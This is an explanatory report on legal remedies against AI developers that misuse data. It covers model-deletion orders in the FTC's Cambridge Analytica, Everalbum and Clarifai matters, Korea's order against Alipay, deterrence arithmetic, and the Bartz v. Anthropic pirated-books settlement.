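# Structural and behavioral remedies for AI developers that break safety or data rules

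## What a remedy can target, and what counts as success

A remedy is what a court or agency orders after a violation, to stop it, undo its effects or prevent a repeat. An order against an AI developer can target what the company made, how it behaves, or who owns and runs it. Authorities have issued few such orders, so most of the evidence on how remedies work comes from antitrust, securities and banking law, where courts and regulators have been splitting, supervising and restricting companies for more than a century.

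### One violation, four orders

Suppose a company obtains two million transcripts of doctors' consultations from a hospital group, under a licence that allows only quality audits. It trains a medical assistant on them anyway and sells the assistant to insurers. What could an authority order?

An artifact remedy is an order aimed at something the violator made or holds. Here the company would have to erase the transcripts and perhaps the assistant and any later model built from it. Lawyers call an order to destroy the model "model deletion" or "algorithmic disgorgement". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, first used it in 2019. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that deletion orders extend to the model because a trained model still works after its training data is gone, and violators usually take the data to build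 the model.

A conduct remedy, which antitrust lawyers call a behavioral remedy, leaves the assistant in place and sets rules the company must follow. It might forbid sales to insurers, require a licence check before every training run, and appoint an outside monitor to report on both for ten years.

A structural remedy changes a company's ownership, boundaries, size or governing bodies. For example, the company might have to sell its medical business, or hand decisions about training data to a board committee that its executives cannot dismiss.

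A fine takes money from the developer but leaves its model, practices and ownership unchanged. Orders usually combine types of remedy. Wilf-Townsend describes the customary package for data violations as a fine, deletion of the data, and enforceable promises about future practice.

A ban on using a model is a conduct remedy, even if it is permanent, because the model still exists and the company could switch it back on. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI, argues that destroying a model adds little to a permanent ban except irreversibility. But irreversibility is a large difference, since destruction throws away all the computation that went into training.

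In antitrust, a "structural" remedy changes a company's assets or businesses, chiefly through divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of a business. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) contrasts this with behavioral relief, which regulates a merged company's conduct or pricing. In *Fixing the Fix*, Moss (2024) writes that a structural remedy reduces the merged firm's added incentive to exploit market power, whereas a behavioral one only requires or forbids particular acts.

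Writers on AI use the word "structural" more loosely. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call model deletion "structural relief". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) applies the same phrase to outside audits of government AI and to procurement reform. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2025, describes model deletion as "behavioral".

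In the cases below, model deletion is an artifact remedy, an audit is a conduct remedy, and "structural" covers only ownership, boundaries, size and governing bodies. The distinction matters because a company that deletes a model keeps its owners, engineers, computers and motives, and can start training a replacement immediately. Selling a division, on the other hand, may transfer the unlawful model intact to the buyer. A good record for divestitures would therefore be weak evidence that deletion works.

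### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters when breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. Let G be the gain from the violation, S the penalty, and p the chance that an authority catches the violator and makes the penalty stick. A company facing a fine keeps G either way and pays S with probability p, so it expects to come out ahead by G − pS. The fine deters when

p × S > G, which is the same as S > G / p.

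Suppose the transcripts were worth $100 million to the company and the chance of being caught is one in five. The fine must then exceed $500 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. A fine of $300 million, three times the gain, would be too small.

Utsunomiya and colleagues measure G mainly as avoided cost, which is the money a developer saves by not licensing the data or producing it lawfully. They write that taking the data becomes "a rational strategy" if the expected penalty is less than the price of a licence.

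Removing the gain has two advantages over fining the company for it. First, the authority no longer has to put a dollar figure on G. Wilf-Townsend counts this among the attractions of deletion, because it is hard to price harms to privacy and hard to work out what fine would worry a very large company. Second, deletion ends the use of the model, whereas a company that has paid a fine has every reason to keep running a profitable model unless each further use brings a further fine.

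Deterrence, though, gets weaker. If the order takes away exactly the gain, a company that is caught is no worse off than if it had obeyed, and one that escapes is $100 million richer. The violation therefore has a positive expected value whenever there is some chance of escape. At p = 0.2, that value is $80 million.

The figures below are the company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, relative to full compliance. In every row, a company that escapes detection gains 100.

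| Order if caught | Position if caught | Expected result at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 300 | −200 | +40 |
| Fine of 500 | −400 | 0 |
| Removal of the gain | 0 | +80 |
| Removal of the gain plus a fine of 400 | −400 | 0 |
| Deletion of a model worth 600, of which the unlawful data contributed 100 | −500 | −20 |

In the last row, deletion deters because it destroys $500 million of value that had nothing to do with the violation. FTC orders have typically covered models built "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. By his estimate, the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the text on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, and under that wording an unlawful file of that size would require deleting the entire model. Wilf-Townsend regards this as the remedy's main defect. He also argues that deletion is not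 true disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the gains from the wrong, because disgorgement has to be proportionate to those gains.

Wilf-Townsend is right about the disproportion, but in this calculation the disproportion is also what deters developers. An authority that limits deletion to the value of the bad data has to add a large fine to restore the deterrent. Kaminski also objects that a court would then have to work out how much of a model's value came from unlawful data, which is the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid.

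Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a rule of "give it back if caught" invites misconduct, and conclude that orders must cover the model as well as the data. But by the same argument, an order that covered the model and removed only the unlawful gain would also invite misconduct.

The condition leaves some things out. No penalty can take more than a company has, so a $500 million fine can take at most $50 million from a start-up worth that much. A developer that can retrain on lawful data for $150 million loses that sum and some months of sales, rather than the full $600 million. If the assistant has already earned $60 million of the $100 million when the order arrives, deletion can take away only the remaining $40 million. Utsunomiya and colleagues make a related point about the head start, the lead over competitors that a company keeps after it has deleted the source files.

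Nobody knows the detection rate, p. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 publicly reported incidents of AI harm and found that a court or agency order had stopped the system in 99 of them, or about 8%. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found punitive consequences of any kind in 114 incidents, 10.75% of its sample, including the arrest of an individual user and the firing of a magazine editor. Neither figure is a detection rate, because many of the incidents broke no law and an undetected data violation would appear in neither collection. But the figures do show that there are few recorded cases of AI enforcement.

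### Three tests, and why each is hard to apply

The three tests for every case below are whether the violator and others stopped breaking the rules, whether anyone evaded the order, and what lawful value the order destroyed.

Stopping a practice means ending it both at the company under order and at its rivals, which may carry on or merely learn to hide it better. Either result is hard to establish without a comparison group. Nobody can observe the same company under a different order, and authorities do not assign remedies at random. If they reserve the harshest orders for the worst offenders, those companies may well reoffend more often than others, and the orders will look useless even if they helped. Settlements add to the difficulty. Wilf-Townsend notes that the FTC resolves almost all its privacy cases this way, so there is usually no judgment establishing what the company did or gained.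 No court had ruled on the agency's model deletion orders when he wrote.

A company can evade an order without openly disobeying it. In *Epic v. Apple*, which Perez discusses, a court ordered Apple to let app makers link to payment pages outside its store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, limited where they could appear, and added a warning screen that the trial court found Apple had designed to deter customers. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order whose text does not address what it did. App makers could see Apple's changes, but outsiders cannot see whether a company has secretly kept a copy of a model. Perez points out that two FTC deletion orders rely on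 the company's own sworn statement that it has complied. Such compliance reports go to the agency, and the public often never reads them. The lack of known evasion after a deletion order is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

The lawful value lost includes the violator's own legitimate work and whatever customers and other companies had built on it. Kaminski reports an argument by the legal scholar Christina Lee that the company that took the data may be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose little from deletion, while innocent businesses that built products on the model lose a great deal. Measuring the loss requires knowing what the model was worth and how much the unlawful data contributed. According to Wilf-Townsend, the FTC's complaints contain no detailed information about the models or how the companies trained them.

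### Pay once or supervise for years

The old argument between structural and conduct remedies is largely about when the burden falls. A divestiture is expensive and disruptive at the start but leaves little to police once the sale is complete. A conduct order costs almost nothing to issue, but someone has to monitor the company for as long as the order lasts.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the department withdrew in April 2022, makes the fullest official case for accepting a remedy's burden at the start. It called structural remedies "clean and certain". It argued that conduct remedies require a company to act against its own profit motive, are hard to draft and enforce, and fit less well over time because the market changes. They also expire, whereas a merger alters incentives indefinitely. The manual's drafting advice applies to any order. Vague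 wording invites circumvention, so the drafter should consider how a judge who took no part in the negotiations will read each clause years later.

Structural orders carry their own risks. A sale needs, among other things, a willing and sophisticated buyer with the ability and incentive to compete, according to Law360's *Google And The Next Frontier Of Divestiture Antitrust Remedy* (2024). A spin-off needs a part of the business that can survive alone. If the court guesses wrong, it has damaged a working company without any benefit, and it cannot easily reverse the order. By contrast, a court can aim a conduct order at the offending practice, leave lawful business alone, and revise the order when circumstances change.

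The Justice Department has changed its position on behavioral remedies several times. *Behavioral Merger Remedies* (Kwoka and Moss, 2011) describes its move from a 2004 guide that preferred divestiture to a 2011 guide that was much more favorable to behavioral terms. In 2018 the department dropped the 2011 guide and went back to the 2004 one, then issued the manual that it withdrew less than two years later. These reversals suggest that the general arguments don't settle which kind of remedy is better, and that much depends on the company and what it did wrong.

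Artifact remedies fit the trade-off awkwardly because deletion, like a divestiture, burdens the developer once, but confirming that no copy survives takes the kind of inspection that a conduct order needs. Deletion alone also does nothing about the next training run. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes graduated remedies for copyright cases, in which a court might order a continuing royalty where a ban would be disproportionate and reserve destruction for exceptional cases, such as willful and continued infringement. In the terms used above, the royalty charges for the gain, while destruction removes it, usually along with much else.

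Enforcers disagree about which of these orders is drastic. In March 2026, *FTC's Meador Says Breakups Not So 'Extreme'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that FTC commissioner Mark Meador sees structural fixes as often the "cleanest" option in antitrust cases. A week later, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quoted him as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

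The antitrust preference for structural remedies applies only partly to AI developers. The 2020 manual dealt with mergers, where the companies were recently separate and the feared harm comes from their combination. The hypothetical medical company took the transcripts because they were valuable and the risk looked small, and a new owner would face the same temptation. Selling the business would help if the company broke the rule because of its old owners or managers. Otherwise, the authority would still have to deal with the model and how the company gets its data.

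## Orders to delete models: Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Alipay and Clarifai

For years, the FTC punished companies for misusing personal data without ordering them to destroy algorithms. In September 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let Google keep whatever it had trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented and, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, objected that the fine would not reverse the value the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm. Less than three months later, the agency issued its first model deletion order, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

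### "In whole or in part"

Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook profiles through an app. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), about 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and through them the company reached 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The app told users it would not collect identifying information, then recorded their Facebook IDs. The company used the data to profile voters and target advertising.

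The FTC's final order gave the company ten days to destroy the data and every algorithm, equation or other work product that came "in whole or in part" from it. The company also had to provide a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with.

The words "in part" set no minimum share of harvested data. Suppose a firm trains one model only on harvested profiles, trains a second on lawful voter files mixed with a few harvested profiles, and makes a third by training the second further on clean data. The firm would have to delete all three, because each originates at least in part from the harvested profiles. It would also have to delete a spreadsheet of voter scores, because "work product" covers more than models.

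Later orders mostly use narrower wording, covering models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the data. This wording may not cover a new model trained from scratch on images that the old model helped to generate, though the Cambridge Analytica wording probably does. Wilf-Townsend cites face-analysis research in which such synthetic images replaced real ones. A developer could train a replacement this way, delete the old model, and argue that the replacement was never trained on the unlawful data.

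The second order, in 2021, went to Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. In 2017 the app began grouping users' photos by the faces in them. Everalbum switched the feature on by default, and until April 2019 most users outside three US states and the European Union could not turn it off. The company also used their photos to train face recognition that it sold to other businesses. Sorenson, writing in a Harvard law journal's digest, notes that the company marketed the technology to police and military clients. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical face data it had extracted without express consent, and the face recognition models trained on users' photos.

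In 2022 the FTC applied the same terms to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app tracked the weight of children as young as eight without proper parental consent. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) points out that the agency did not allege that WW had trained any algorithm on the children's data. WW may therefore have had no algorithm to delete. By January 2025 at least ten settlements contained a deletion clause, including those with the camera maker Ring, the education platform Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the antivirus firm Avast and several sellers of location data.

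The model-deletion clause varied between orders and was not always included. Ring's order excused deletion that was "technically infeasible". In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings and using them to improve its speech recognition. The order barred Amazon from training on such recordings but did not require it to delete its existing models. A company considering a violation therefore had reason to discount the threat of deletion, since it might escape detection and, even if caught, might be allowed to keep its models.

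### What *AMG Capital* took away

The clause spread while the FTC was losing its main way of obtaining money. For decades the agency had used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction, to make companies repay their gains as well as stop their conduct. A trial court ordered a payday-lending business to pay $1.27 billion under that section. In April 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section allows orders about future conduct but not retrospective payments such as restitution or disgorgement.

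The FTC can still seek money in other ways. It can seek civil penalties when a company violates an existing order or certain laws, such as the one on children's privacy. It can also seek refunds for consumers through a slower administrative process. But it cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under section 5, the general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct that it uses in most privacy cases.

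Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives *AMG Capital* because it takes no money and only prevents future use of the model. On this argument, the remedy is safer in law if it is not really disgorgement, even though its supporters at the FTC called it that. In her review for Jotwell, Kaminski adds that Chopra and his fellow commissioner Rebecca Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. The Cambridge Analytica order came in 2019 and the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, both before the ruling. *AMG Capital* therefore can't be the origin of the clause, though it may explain why the clause became common.

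After the ruling, the FTC can order a company to delete a model for a first deception, but it cannot also fine the company. By the earlier arithmetic, deletion alone can deter only if the company still has the model and the model is worth much more than the value the unlawful data added to it.

### What the first two companies lost

Cambridge Analytica had little left to lose when it received the first model deletion order. It had filed for bankruptcy eighteen months earlier, in May 2018, and did not contest the case. Research Live (2019) remarked that the order's impact was unclear. The order also required the company to delete harvested data that it had certified to Facebook, years earlier, as already deleted. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of that data survived.

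The FTC's settlements with two individuals probably had more practical effect than its action against the company, because the individuals, unlike the company, could start again elsewhere. Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, the app's developer, each accepted limits on how they could do business in future and agreed to destroy personal information they had collected.

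When Everalbum's settlement became final in May 2021, the company had closed the Ever app and was operating a face recognition business under the name Paravision, MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported. The company said it had already deleted the data and the algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It had released a replacement model in September 2020 that, by its own account, used no data from Ever's users, and it continued to sell face recognition after the order.

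On this account, the order's burden on Everalbum was roughly the expense of retraining plus any loss of accuracy, and the company had borne both before the order took effect. It kept its engineers and whatever customers it had won with the earlier models. Illinois users had also brought a class action under their state's biometric privacy law. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that the suit was settled in February 2021. Everalbum may have retrained as much because of that suit, or bad publicity, as because of the FTC.

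The Everalbum case did improve transparency in one way. A privacy group asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report so that people wouldn't have to file freedom-of-information requests for it. The agency agreed, citing public interest in the deletion, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Publication lets outsiders look for gaps in the company's account, but not inspect its servers.

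### Alipay's scoring model

In a South Korean case, the regulator could both fine companies and order a model destroyed. Kakao Pay is a Korean mobile wallet that customers can use to pay in Apple's App Store. Those payments passed through Alipay, the Chinese payments platform, which also calculated a "non-sufficient funds" score for Apple. The score estimated whether a customer would have enough money to cover all of their App Store purchases.

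According to the announcement by Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay the data to build the scoring model in three batches between April and July 2018. The batches covered about 16 million people and 24 types of information, including scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers each person had made in the past week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day so that Alipay could calculate the scores. By the end, it had passed on the details of about 40 million people without proper consent. It sent Android users' data too, although they had no use for an App Store score and iPhone users made up less than a fifth of its customers.

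In January 2025 the commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.16 million. It fined Apple 2.4 billion won, about $1.68 million, plus a further 2.2 million won, for failing to tell users that it had entrusted their data to Alipay. The commission did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the scoring model, and described the order as addressing the root cause of the violations.

Kakao Pay sued after it was fined the equivalent of about ten US cents for each person whose data it sent abroad. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against the company on 11 June 2026. The court found that customers had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data for identity checks and billing, but had not clearly consented to a transfer abroad or to credit-style scoring. The suit concerned only the sanctions on Kakao Pay, so the court did not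 have to decide whether the commission could order Alipay to destroy a model.

Neither the commission's announcement nor Sung's report of the judgment confirms that Alipay destroyed the model. The announcement also gives no deadline and does not identify anyone to check compliance. The commission demanded more three months later, when it acted against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek. According to an opinion piece published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the commission ordered follow-up compliance audits as well as the deletion of exported data.

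Even if Alipay complied in full, it may have lost little. Kakao Pay had stopped sending data eight months before the order. A model built on balances and the past week's payments needs fresh data to produce a useful score, so Alipay had probably already lost the ability to score Kakao Pay's customers. Destroying the model would mainly have stopped Alipay from applying what the model had learned to another product. By then Alipay had been supplying Apple with scores for almost five years.

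### Clarifai and the cost of waiting

The longest delay so far was in the case of Clarifai, a face recognition company that deleted its models even though another company was accused of breaking the law. In 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic details. It signed no formal agreement, put no limits on how Clarifai could use the data and did not tell its users, although its privacy policy promised not to share their data this way.

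The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC opened an inquiry after a newspaper article in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. The settlement forbids them to misrepresent their data practices for 20 years. It imposes no fine, because section 5 allows none for this type of violation, and does not require the companies to run a privacy compliance programme or notify the people in the photos. On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models.

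Twelve years is a long time in face recognition. To see what delay does to deletion, take an invented model that will earn its owner $100 million over its lifetime, and suppose that the earnings still to come halve every year as better models appear. After t years the amount left for an order to destroy is

$100 million × (1/2)^t.

If the order arrives after three years, it destroys $12.5 million and the owner keeps $87.5 million. After twelve years it destroys about $24,000.

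An authority can partly make up for a low chance of detection by raising the penalty, but it cannot make deletion more severe. In the three-year example, an owner certain of being caught would still come out $87.5 million ahead, before training costs. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the authority would have to add a fine of $487.5 million to make the violation unprofitable on average, but the FTC could not have fined OkCupid at all.

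Delay also gives a developer that knows it is under investigation time to train a clean replacement and switch customers over before the order comes. Everalbum had its replacement on sale four months before the FTC announced the settlement. The original model can also spread in the meantime. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta would not cover the millions of copies of its Llama models that other people have downloaded, since court orders generally bind only the parties to the case.

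The example assumes that the owner does not update the model. But developers often build each version on the last, so an order covering models developed "in whole or in part" from the data can require deletion of a valuable new model because of data used in an obsolete one. A delay then makes the order harsher, possibly far harsher than the original violation deserved.

### How much tainted data should condemn a model

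Wilf-Townsend objects to the "no bad bytes" rule because the size of the penalty depends on the size of the model rather than the seriousness of the wrong. He accepts that the FTC's orders were plausibly proportionate, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built fairly specialised tools that drew much of their value from the unlawful data. But he doubts that orders will stay proportionate once private plaintiffs can ask for the same remedy.

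Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and a blogger whose post was used to train it has suffered $1,000 of harm. If there is a 1% chance that a court will order deletion, the developer faces an expected loss of $10 million and might sensibly pay the blogger $5 million to drop the claim. That payment would depend on the model's value and the risk of deletion rather than on the harm, and it would give other bloggers a reason to bring similar claims.

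Wilf-Townsend would have a judge begin with two rough estimates, of what the model is worth and of how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If the data supplied most of the value, deletion is likely to be appropriate. If it did not, the judge should consider whether something else justifies so heavy an order:

- **Culpability.** A company that broke the law knowingly, or ignored repeated warnings, has a weaker claim to leniency than one that bought a dataset in good faith.
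- **Hardship.** The judge compares what the defendant would lose with the harm the plaintiff would suffer if the model survived, and also considers the public. Wilf-Townsend's model here is the law on buildings that stray over a property line. Courts often order the owner to remove the encroachment, but usually refuse if it is small, innocent and very expensive to undo, and award money instead.
- **Alternatives.** Further training or output filters might stop the model from reproducing private or copyrighted material. A court might also charge the company a fee each time the material appears. Machine unlearning is another candidate, though he finds the existing methods flawed.

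The first step would probably settle two of the cases above. Alipay built its score on Kakao Pay's records. Everalbum mixed its users' private photos with public datasets, but anyone could get the public ones, so the private photos probably made the product worth buying. Clarifai is a harder case because nobody outside the company knows how much three million dating photos added to its models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, but the company did ask for the photos, and its founder had good reason to wonder whether OkCupid's users had agreed.

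Some defenders of deletion regard the disproportion as useful, because very large companies have shrugged off very large fines. Slaughter wrote that the remedy should make clear to companies tempted to collect training data illegally that it is "Not worth it". Another answer, from Kaminski, is that estimating the tainted share brings back the valuation problem deletion was meant to avoid. Her objection is strongest for models between the extremes. Wilf-Townsend is right that a judge needs no precise figures to see that one novel contributes little to a general-purpose language model, or that Cambridge Analytica's profiles contributed nearly everything to its own. But many commercial products consist of a general model with further training on a small, specialised dataset. Lee gives the example of a legal assistant built on GPT-4 and refined with some 30,000 legal questions. Those questions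 are a tiny fraction of the training data but may be most of the reason lawyers pay for the product. Deciding how much they contributed would involve a long and expensive dispute between the two sides' experts.

Wilf-Townsend argues that the effect of a deletion order depends on who seeks it. In a private suit, the developer can pay the plaintiff after the judgment not to enforce the order, so the model survives if it is worth more to the developer than its deletion is to the plaintiff. An agency cannot easily sell permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so a model it orders deleted is likely to be destroyed even if everyone affected would have preferred compensation. Agencies therefore have reason to be more careful than private plaintiffs about seeking deletion, although so far agencies are the ones that have obtained the orders.

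### Who bears the loss

Lee's criticism is that "algorithmic disgorgement" has become a name for two remedies. Data-based deletion destroys a model because of how the developer made it, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based deletion destroys a model because of the harm it does in operation, even if all its training data was lawful. This second remedy is closer to a product recall, which depends on whether the product keeps failing in normal use. But a recall can involve a warning label, a repair or complete withdrawal, while a deletion order allows only complete withdrawal.

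The distinction helps to show when an order targets the wrong thing. If an employer's software rejects older applicants because someone set it to, an order to stop rejecting people for their age and to interview those turned away addresses the discrimination, while destroying any models the employer trained on the applications does not.

Her second objection is the supply-chain problem mentioned earlier. Because deletion is tied to the data, the loss falls on whoever holds the model, even if someone else broke the law, and then on customers who may not know where the model came from.

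The OkCupid and Clarifai case closely matches the first half of Lee's description. OkCupid broke its promise to its users and paid nothing, while Clarifai deleted its models. The Korean regulator handled a similar transfer better by fining Kakao Pay, which sent the data, and ordering Alipay, which received it, to destroy the model. Alipay also had a role in the transfer, since Kakao Pay had extracted the data in the form Alipay asked for. The comparison suggests that some of the unfairness Lee describes comes from the limits on the FTC's power to fine, not from deletion itself.

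The objection that deletion harms customers is harder to answer. If thousands of businesses run on one general-purpose model, an order against it interrupts all of them. Lee points out that the disruption would vary a great deal among them. A business that has only written instructions for a chatbot can probably switch to a competitor's model fairly easily, but one that has paid for further training of the model may have to start again.

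The usual reply is that a harmful model remains harmful even if its current owner did nothing wrong. Tiffany Li, a law professor who helped to popularise the remedy, calls the traces that deleted data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow". A model trained on unlawfully obtained medical records can still be used to infer things about patients, whoever owns it. This argument is strong when the model can reveal or infer something private, but weak if the unlawful data has left no trace that could hurt anybody.

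Another reply is that the threat of losing a supplier might make customers more careful. A hospital that could lose its diagnostic software overnight has a reason to ask where the training data came from, and suppliers with good records would win business. The IAPP piece advises companies to keep auditable records of this kind. But none of the cases above shows customers behaving this way, and a small business can't audit a model trained on trillions of words.

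The FTC has extended some orders to third parties. Rite Aid had to tell companies that had received its customers' images to delete them, along with any models derived from them. Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if such a company refused, since it never agreed to the settlement. According to Kaminski, Lee still accepts that the recall version of deletion may be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm very large.

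The models in these cases were specialised tools for profiling voters, recognising faces and scoring payments. An order to delete a frontier developer's general-purpose model would put far more lawful work at risk. A court could limit the disruption by giving customers six months to find another supplier, but the developer would keep earning money from the model and training its successor during that time.

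## Anthropic's pirated books: the files destroyed, the models kept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books, it agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete any models.

### The 2025 ruling

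Anthropic could have bought the books, but it took them from pirate sites to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog", according to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. He took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Engineers trained models on parts of all three collections.

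Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and began buying millions of print books, often second-hand, while keeping the pirated files. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He held that training was fair use because it used the books to produce something different and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy. But he held that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated books, including ones it had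 decided never to train on, and he sent that claim to trial.

If training on a book is lawful, a court has little basis for ordering the model destroyed. Whether Alsup's ruling covers training on pirated copies is open to argument. His order treats the training copies as fair use without excluding those made from pirated files, but the plaintiffs' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes the ruling as covering books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

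In July 2025 Alsup allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone who owned a qualifying registered copyright in the LibGen and PiLiMi books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringes wilfully. For the 482,460 works eventually listed, the maximum would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic settled in August, about three months before the trial date.

### What the settlement requires

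Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement and entered final judgment on 20 July 2026. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy all the original files it downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi, and any copies that originate from them, within thirty days of final judgment. The deadline was therefore 19 August. Anthropic must then certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, but the agreement does not require it to let anyone inspect its servers.

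Any legal duty to preserve evidence overrides the deadline. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog about publishing for authors, mentions lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement. Anthropic may have to keep some of the files until those suits end. The agreement also lets Anthropic keep its scans of the books it bought, and the destruction clause does not mention Books3.

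One objector asked the court to order the models deleted. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She cited Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. That statement doesn't cover Books3, or models that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic's engineers had also tested how different selections of pirated and bought books affected training, and deleting the books doesn't erase whatever they learned about which ones improve a model.

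In return, the owners of the listed works gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and training on those works. They kept all claims about what the models output and about anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. The agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

The settlement comes to about $3,000 a work, which authors and publishers often split equally. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that law firms left out of the $101.6 million fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A class member filed a broader appeal on 31 August, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. Despite the appeals, the administrator announced on its website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that it expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November.

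### Does $1.5 billion deter?

The answer depends on what Anthropic gained, and that depends on what the law required it to do. If training on bought books is lawful, Anthropic only had to buy them. Alsup recorded that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books but gave no price per book, so the table assumes $20 each, including scanning. If the law requires a training licence, the cost is far higher. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 a title for three years of AI training, split equally between author and publisher.

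| Comparison | Amount | Settlement as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 7 million books at $20 | $140 million | 10.7 |
| Buying only the 482,460 listed works at $20 | $9.6 million | 155 |
| Licensing the listed works at $5,000 | $2.4 billion | 0.6 |
| Usual minimum damages, $750 a work | $362 million | 4.1 |
| Maximum damages, $150,000 a work | $72.4 billion | 0.02 |

The settlement is a heavy penalty compared with the cost of buying the books. Under the earlier rule that a penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of paying it, $1.5 billion would deter a company from pirating books to save $140 million if the chance of paying were above about 9%. But the settlement is less than licensing the books would have cost, so it would not deter a company trying to avoid licensing fees, even if that company were certain to pay.

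Neither comparison includes the value of having the books early. Anthropic had five million LibGen books almost three years before it started buying books in bulk. It released Claude in March 2023 and, by the time of Alsup's ruling, was earning more than $1 billion a year from it. If having the books early was worth another $1 billion, the settlement deters only if the chance of having to pay it is above 76%. Nobody outside the company knows what the head start was worth. It was probably worth less if, as Anthropic states, LibGen and PiLiMi were never used to train a released model.

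The payment exceeded the annual revenue figure in Alsup's order, but Anthropic could afford it. In September 2025, days before the parties filed the settlement, the company announced it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than 1% of that valuation, and Anthropic could pay it in instalments over two years.

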